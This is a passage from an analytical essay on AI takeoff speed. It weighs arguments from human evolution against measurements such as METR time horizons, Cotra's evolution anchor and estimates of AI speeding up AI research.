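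Pope still considers a fast takeoff possible. AI systems could speed up AI research, with the pace rising sharply once they contribute more than people do, or they could collect their own training data much faster than human scientists can. He expects either route to be less abrupt than the human case. His argument therefore removes one reason to expect a fast takeoff but does not rule one out.

### Was culture a one-time gain?

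Yudkowsky had considered a version of this objection ten years earlier. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he asks whether the human advantage came mostly from crossing a communication threshold that can be crossed only once. Going from no shared knowledge to a little might matter far more than going from a little to a lot. He replies that the printing press seems to have brought larger gains than speech or writing did, even though people could already share knowledge. He also doubts that such a young species has crossed every important threshold, since people can't copy their minds, add hardware to their brains or rewrite their own thinking.

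These are good reasons to expect further gains, but they don't show that the gains will be sudden. The benefits of printing took centuries to appear. And because AI models already learn from most of what people have written, some of the largest gains from sharing knowledge may have come early in AI's development.

*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a later review of the exchange, argues that Pope focuses on how people pass on ideas and neglects how they judge them. People can discard ideas that don't make sense and keep building on the rest. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, despite receiving no new data. An AI that could do this in every field might go far beyond existing human knowledge. The author thought public models at the time had this ability only to a very limited extent.

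This is a serious gap in Pope's account, because more training data is not the only way to learn more. It also makes the forecast depend on how quickly AI's judgment improves, which researchers can study directly. If judgment improves gradually, and in some fields before others, the whole process could still be fairly smooth.

The website of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also draws on the ape–human case to warn that there could be little time to react. The case shows that modest differences between minds can eventually have enormous effects. It is much weaker evidence that those effects would come quickly, because people took hundreds of thousands of years to invent farming even after cumulative culture became important.

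### How AI development differs from evolution

Many of the disagreements come from differences between natural selection and engineering. Some of these differences would make AI progress faster, and some would make it smoother:

| | Human evolution | AI development | Likely effect on takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the process favors | Survival and reproduction | Useful abilities | Smoother, because developers seek gains early |
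| Limits on size | The body's energy supply and the birth canal | Money, chips and electricity | Faster, with room for much larger systems |
| Copying | Every child has to learn from the beginning | Developers can copy a trained model | Faster, and more abrupt once a model is useful |
| Redesign | A helpful gene may take 20,000 years to spread | Developers can test a new design in days or months | Faster in calendar time |
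| Self-improvement | People can't redesign their brains | AI can help design AI | Faster, and possibly more abrupt |
| Sharing between rivals | Hominin genes did not spread to chimpanzees | Ideas often spread between companies | A smaller lead for any one AI |
| Gaps in ability | An animal has to do everything it needs to survive | People can do what the AI can't | Smoother, because weak AI is already useful |
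| Existing knowledge | Early humans had to create their culture | Models learn from human writing | An early boost, then smoother |

We can't simply add up the rows, because a faster takeoff need not be more abrupt. If developers can redesign an AI a million times as fast as evolution can redesign a brain, the curve shrinks along the time axis but keeps its shape. A smooth process that took a million years would then take one year and still be smooth, though people living through it might call it sudden.

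The potential for larger size also has mixed implications for AI takeoff. Birth probably did not strictly limit hominin brain size, since Neanderthals' brains were at least as large as ours. An AI can grow far larger than any skull would allow, but each increase costs money, so its growth may come in stages that outsiders can see.

Whether rivals share improvements affects who gains power more than it affects how fast AI improves. Yudkowsky thinks humans pulled far ahead of chimpanzees partly because useful mutations couldn't cross between the species. Poorer countries, by contrast, often catch up with richer ones because they can import technology. If AI companies keep their best ideas secret, or build systems too different to exchange improvements, one company could pull far ahead. If ideas spread easily, many systems would improve together, perhaps just as quickly.

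Abilities have also appeared in a different order in AI than in evolution. Language came very late in human evolution, but AI models learned to write fluently before they could do many things that animals find easy. Yudkowsky argued in 2013 that an AI at the level of *Homo erectus* should soon reach human level, because evolution took far longer to produce *Homo erectus* than to get from there to us. He would have been astonished if engineers had needed 80 years to reach the *Homo erectus* level and another 90 to reach ours. But AI has no clear *Homo erectus* stage to measure from, so the relative lengths of the two evolutionary periods are of little use for predicting when AI will reach human level.

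### One large step or a long acceleration?

The ape–human argument doesn't need premise 1, so the weakness of the evidence for a long acceleration is no objection to it. Yudkowsky's claim about returns would work even if hominin brains had grown at a constant percentage rate, every other lineage, including whales and crows, had stayed the same, and the gaps between major transitions had not shrunk.

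The two arguments can conflict. Kurzweil describes humans as the next stage of a process that had been speeding up for billions of years, appearing more or less on schedule, while Soares describes them as breaking sharply away from earlier trends. The more surprising the human leap was, the better it supports Soares's argument and the worse it fits Kurzweil's smooth curve. A forecaster who cites the leap as evidence for both arguments is counting it twice.

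They also differ on how much warning to expect. If AI continues a smooth acceleration, past trends should show roughly when the fastest changes will come. If a single step made the difference, the trends before it could look ordinary, and extrapolating ape brain growth from 7 million years ago would not have predicted the Moon landing.

Whether the human case counts as a single step depends partly on the time scale. The 600,000 years since cumulative culture apparently became important are brief next to 4 billion years of evolution, but they span about 24,000 human generations. Over that period, brains grew, toolmaking became more complex, and art, farming and industry appeared at widely separated times. Nobody knows whether the right unit for comparing this change with AI is a year, a generation or a training run.

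## How much weight should the evolutionary record have in an AI takeoff forecast?

Even without a way to convert evolutionary time into AI time, a forecaster might learn something from the record. Bayes's rule shows how much. The forecaster starts with a prior, which is the probability they gave to a fast takeoff before looking at the evidence, and writes it as odds. They then multiply by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if takeoff will be fast than if it will be slow:

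new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A ratio of 4 turns even odds (50%) into 4 to 1 (80%). A ratio of 1 changes nothing, however striking the evidence looks.

### A worked example

The evolutionary record bears on AI only if the two processes have something important in common. Let p be the probability that they do, and L the likelihood ratio if they do. If they don't, the record is equally likely whether takeoff is fast or slow, so the ratio is 1. Averaging the two cases gives:

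effective ratio ≈ p × L + (1 − p)

(This is approximate because it assumes that the record is about as probable when it is irrelevant as when it is relevant and takeoff is slow.)

If, for illustration, p is 10% and L is 4, the effective ratio is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 = 1.3. This raises a 50% chance of a fast takeoff to about 57%, and a 20% chance to about 25%. The table gives the chance of a fast takeoff for other illustrative values, starting from 50%.

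| Chance that the record is relevant | L = 2 | L = 4 | L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50.2% | 50.7% | 52% |
| 10% | 52% | 57% | 66% |
| 30% | 57% | 66% | 79% |
| 100% | 67% | 80% | 91% |

A large enough L can overcome a small p. With p at 10%, an L of 100 would raise the probability of a fast takeoff from 50% to 92%. But an L of 100 means that we would be a hundred times as likely to find the fossils and tools we have in a world heading for a fast takeoff as in one that isn't. A ratio that high is hard to defend while researchers still disagree about whether hominin brain growth sped up at all.

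L can also be below 1, for example if steady growth in animal brains counts as evidence for steady growth in AI. With p at 10%, the effective ratio can't fall below 0.9, so the record could lower a 50% forecast only to about 47%.

### Evidence that would turn up either way

Milestone lists tend to look accelerating whether or not evolution really accelerated, because of how people choose the events. Suppose such a list had a 95% chance of looking this way if evolution accelerated and a 90% chance if it didn't. The likelihood ratio would be 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06, which would raise the probability of premise 1 from 50% to about 51%. If premise 1 has only a 10% chance of being relevant to AI, the effective likelihood ratio for a fast takeoff is at most about 1.006.

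Whale and elephant skulls are better evidence because they could easily have turned out either way.

### Reasons for more weight and for less

One reason to take the long record seriously is that people who build detailed models of a new technology are often overconfident, and a base rate (how often something happened in past cases) can temper that. The largest changes of pace in the record did not look likely in advance. For example, someone in 1700 who knew only the farming economy would probably have given almost no probability to industrial growth rates.

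Base rates can guard against overconfidence in dramatic change, but they can also make people slow to notice it. The AI forecaster Tom Davidson, for example, built a forecast mostly from base rates. According to a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, he treated the search for artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a series of trials that had all failed so far, and got an 8% chance of success by 2036. That was a reasonable starting point for someone with no other information, but by 2026 most forecasts of AGI ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s, according to the retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*.

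The main reason for giving evolution less weight is that it happened on one planet. Whales, crows and apes share ancestors, genes and mass extinctions, so they aren't independent trials. Under the usual formula for correlated data, n cases with an average correlation of ρ carry as much information about their mean as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent cases. Nine lineages with a correlation of 0.5 would count as only 1.8 independent cases.

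The other problem is that natural selection and engineering work differently, and better fossils would not solve it. A perfect record of hominin brains would raise or lower L but leave p unchanged.

### Hanson, Yudkowsky and the outside view

Forecasters often defend the use of long-run history as taking the "outside view", which means judging a case by the record of comparable cases. In the 1970s, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman worked with a team that was writing a school curriculum in Israel. Its members took the inside view, relying on their own plan, and expected to finish in about two years. Then one of them recalled that around 40% of similar teams had never finished, and that the others had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took eight years to finish.

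Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over how this applies to AI in a 2008 debate on the blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson wanted forecasters to use concepts that had already explained many past cases, and he looked to earlier changes in growth mode. Yudkowsky replied that the outside view works when the new case has the same kind of causes as the old ones, as a new curriculum project does with earlier projects. For AI he recommended a "weak inside view", in which the forecaster reasons about causes but accepts that this will rarely give exact dates or speeds.

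Hanson is right that a convincing but untested causal story can be badly wrong. But his reference class (the past cases he compares AI with) contains three jumps, one of which depends on treating brains and economies as the same kind of thing. Other people can choose other classes. New technologies have mostly spread gradually, economic growth has been fairly steady since 1950, and the step from apes to humans happened once. These classes imply very different forecasts, and the outside view has no rule for choosing among them.

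Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, proposed in a 2021 post, *Taboo "Outside View"*, that people stop using the term "outside view". He argued that research on forecasting supports comparison with a suitable reference class, but that people had begun to use the term for extrapolating trends, drawing analogies, deferring to experts and distrusting strange conclusions. In his view, using one name for all of these makes the weaker methods seem better supported than they are.

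His advice is useful here because the evolutionary arguments use different methods, and a good track record for one method is no evidence for the others. Kurzweil extrapolates a trend, Hanson uses a small reference class, and the ape–human argument is an analogy with a single case.

### Cotra's evolution anchor

One well-known forecast gave evolution an explicit weight, although it used the total amount of computation in evolution instead of its pace. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. She measured computation in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. One of her six hypotheses, the "evolution anchor", was that training would take about as much computation as all animal brains had performed since the first neurons:

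- Neurons have existed for about 600 million years, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds.
- About 10²¹ tiny animals such as nematode worms were alive at any time, each performing about 10⁴ FLOP per second, for a total of 10²⁵.
- Multiplying the two gives 10⁴¹ FLOP.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives the figure as 10⁴⁵, but Cotra's report has 10⁴¹.

Cotra gave this hypothesis a weight of about 10%. She gave another 10% to the possibility that training would take even more compute, and the remaining 80% to hypotheses that require less compute, based mostly on the size of the human brain. She acknowledged that the estimate was rough and wrote that she had spent less time on this hypothesis than on any other.

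The true figure could be lower, because evolution used far larger populations than an efficient search would need, and luck often decided which animals survived. It could also be higher. Sempere (2022) objects in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* that the anchor leaves out the computation needed to simulate the environment in which the animals lived. Observation selection effects are another reason the figure could be higher, since evolution may have been lucky to produce human intelligence with so little computation.

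The largest training runs of 2026 probably used around 10²⁷ FLOP. Developers rarely publish the figure, so this is an extrapolation from Epoch AI's estimate of about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Google's 2022 PaLM model and the growth rate that *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* cites, 3.6-fold a year. Such a run is a hundred trillion times smaller than the evolution anchor. Algorithms have also improved about threefold a year, so it achieves roughly what 10³⁰ FLOP would have achieved in 2020, which is still a hundred billion times less than the anchor.

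Models trained with that much computation already do a substantial part of AI research, so evolution's total computation now looks like a very loose upper limit. Cotra partly expected this, since she thought it about 90% likely that 10⁴¹ FLOP or less would be enough.

The anchor also mattered less to her forecast than one might expect. Her median date was around 2050, and *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes the error mainly to the speed of algorithmic progress, which she had put at about 30% a year when it was about 200%. Together with smaller errors, this led her to expect effective computation to grow 3.6-fold a year, when it grew 10.7-fold. The table shows how long it would take, at constant growth, to get from the 10²³ FLOP of the largest runs around 2020 to several of her median estimates.

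| Hypothesis | FLOP needed | Years at 3.6-fold a year | Years at 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human lifetime of learning, adjusted upward | 10²⁸ | 9 | 5 |
| Brain-sized network, medium-length tasks | 3 × 10³⁴ | 21 | 11 |
| Brain-sized network, long tasks | 10³⁸ | 27 | 15 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 32 | 17 |

(Cotra expected growth to slow eventually, so her own dates were later.) The medium-length and evolution hypotheses differ by a factor of about 3 million, but at the faster growth rate this moves the date by only six years. Getting the growth rate wrong moves the date by 10 to 15 years in the same two rows. People can measure the growth rate, and better data on it would have improved the forecast far more than better data on nematodes.

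The anchor estimates when enough computation will be available. It doesn't estimate how fast takeoff will be after that, so two people who agreed on the anchor could still disagree about takeoff speed.

### Measured progress on long tasks

The evaluation nonprofit METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that AI can do. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which it calls the model's 50% time horizon. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates how quickly the longest horizons have doubled:

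| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

A forecaster who expects acceleration would hope to find shrinking doubling times like these in the fossil record, but a single speed-up could also produce them. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes a single speed-up around 2024, when developers began letting models reason for longer before answering. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, predicted that growth would slow again once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) took up a large share of computing budgets. As with the hominin skulls, a few overlapping periods can't show whether this was the only speed-up or the first of many.

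The choice of scale can matter too. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models passed through this easier range as their time horizons rose from about 4 minutes with GPT-4 in 2023 to about 60 minutes with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, so some of the apparent speed-up may come from the scale.

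It probably doesn't all come from there. Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 320 minutes, a doubling about every 113 days on the harder part of the scale. That comparison uses only two models, and the range for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes.

The doubling time of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while individual horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3. In January, METR had human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the others.

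Even with these problems, the measurements carry much more weight than fossils. METR's first report suggested that doublings might now take three to five months. METR's estimate for models since 2023 has a range of 107 to 161 days. If that is a 95% range, the estimate is about 1,500 times as likely with a doubling time of four months as with one that stayed at 196 days. The real uncertainty is larger, partly because the estimate includes some of the models that prompted the suggestion of faster doubling. If the errors are twice as large as the range implies, the ratio falls to about 6.

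That ratio is about the growth of task lengths, so applying it to takeoff requires another p, the probability that task lengths are a good guide to takeoff. If p is 50%, again for illustration, the effective ratio is 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 = 3.5, which moves even odds to 78%, compared with 57% in the evolutionary example. The measurement counts for more than the evolutionary record mainly because it comes from AI itself, which makes a p of 50% believable.

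Measurements can also show within months that a forecast was wrong, which isn't possible for an argument from hominin evolution. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt revisited his argument that AI time horizons might jump to eight hours by August 2025. They had grown about 50% faster than the historical rate, but without any very large jump, and he revised his views.

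### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The most direct evidence about takeoff is whether AI has begun to speed up its own development. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The share can't keep growing this fast for long, because two more doublings would take it past 100%. It also doesn't measure how much faster the work goes, since AI may take over the easy parts first.

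METR tried to measure the speed itself, with staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) warns that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the main results:

- Anthropic's models have improved on a broad index of benchmarks 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8.
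- Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9.
- Including all developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4.
- METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

On the simplest reading, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before, and AI accounts for the rest. METR stresses that attributing the rest to AI depends on judgment. But even a rough figure is evidence for the feedback that premise 2 requires, and it comes from the system being forecast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasizes that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further. He suggests that full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI drives its own development, could be less than a year away. He rightly calls this a naive extrapolation, since a single doubling of speed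 doesn't establish that another will follow.

### Models of AI-driven research

Economists and forecasters have built models of what happens when AI does most AI research. The central parameter in the best-known model, r, comes from Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's 2025 report, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, better software means more research effort, so each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

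Davidson's later work put r at about 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. The table assumes, for illustration, that the first doubling takes four months.

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for five doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times as long | 33 years |
| 1 | The same | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 16 months |
| 3.6 | 39% shorter | 9 months |

The range for r extends from well below 1 to well above 1, so either a fizzle or an explosion is possible under the model. But r at least has a definite meaning in AI research, and more data on algorithms could narrow its range. Yudkowsky's question about returns on hominin brains has the same form, but fossils don't provide enough evidence to answer it, even for hominins.

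The main criticism is that AI research requires both ideas and the computing power to test them. If a thousand times as many AI researchers have to share the same chips, they may spend most of their time waiting. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tested this in 2025 with data from leading AI companies. Labor could easily replace computing power in one version of their analysis, but hardly at all in another, which allowed for experiments growing along with the largest models. METR did not find a bottleneck at Anthropic, which is some evidence against a severe limit at the current speed, but a proper test would require AI to be doing much more of the research.

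In the AI Futures Project's model, takeoff speed depends heavily on "research taste", the ability to choose experiments worth running. Progress accelerates if taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. The blogger titotal criticized an earlier model from the same group because one version assumed that each doubling of AI's time horizon would take 10% less time than the last. That makes the curve hyperbolic, so it reaches infinity within a few years almost regardless of where it starts. The assumption that doubling times keep shrinking needs as much support in a model of AI as in a chart of evolution.

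### Questions that measurements leave open

Current measurements cover tasks that people can check. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also reports that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse when a task calls for judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

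Nobody can yet measure how AI will improve once it is far better than people, because no such systems exist to test and people may be unable to grade their work. The value of r could also change as AI improves. Forecasters have to fill these gaps with priors, and the evolutionary record can inform those priors. For example, the ape–human case is a reason not to assume that progress must level off near the human level, but it is much weaker evidence about how fast progress will be.

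The hominin case might also be weak evidence that judgment could improve suddenly once several supporting abilities are good enough. A likelihood ratio of around 1.3 seems about right. But METR can repeat its judgment tests on each new generation of models, and a forecaster would learn more about whether the improvement is sudden from two or three rounds of results than from the hominin record.
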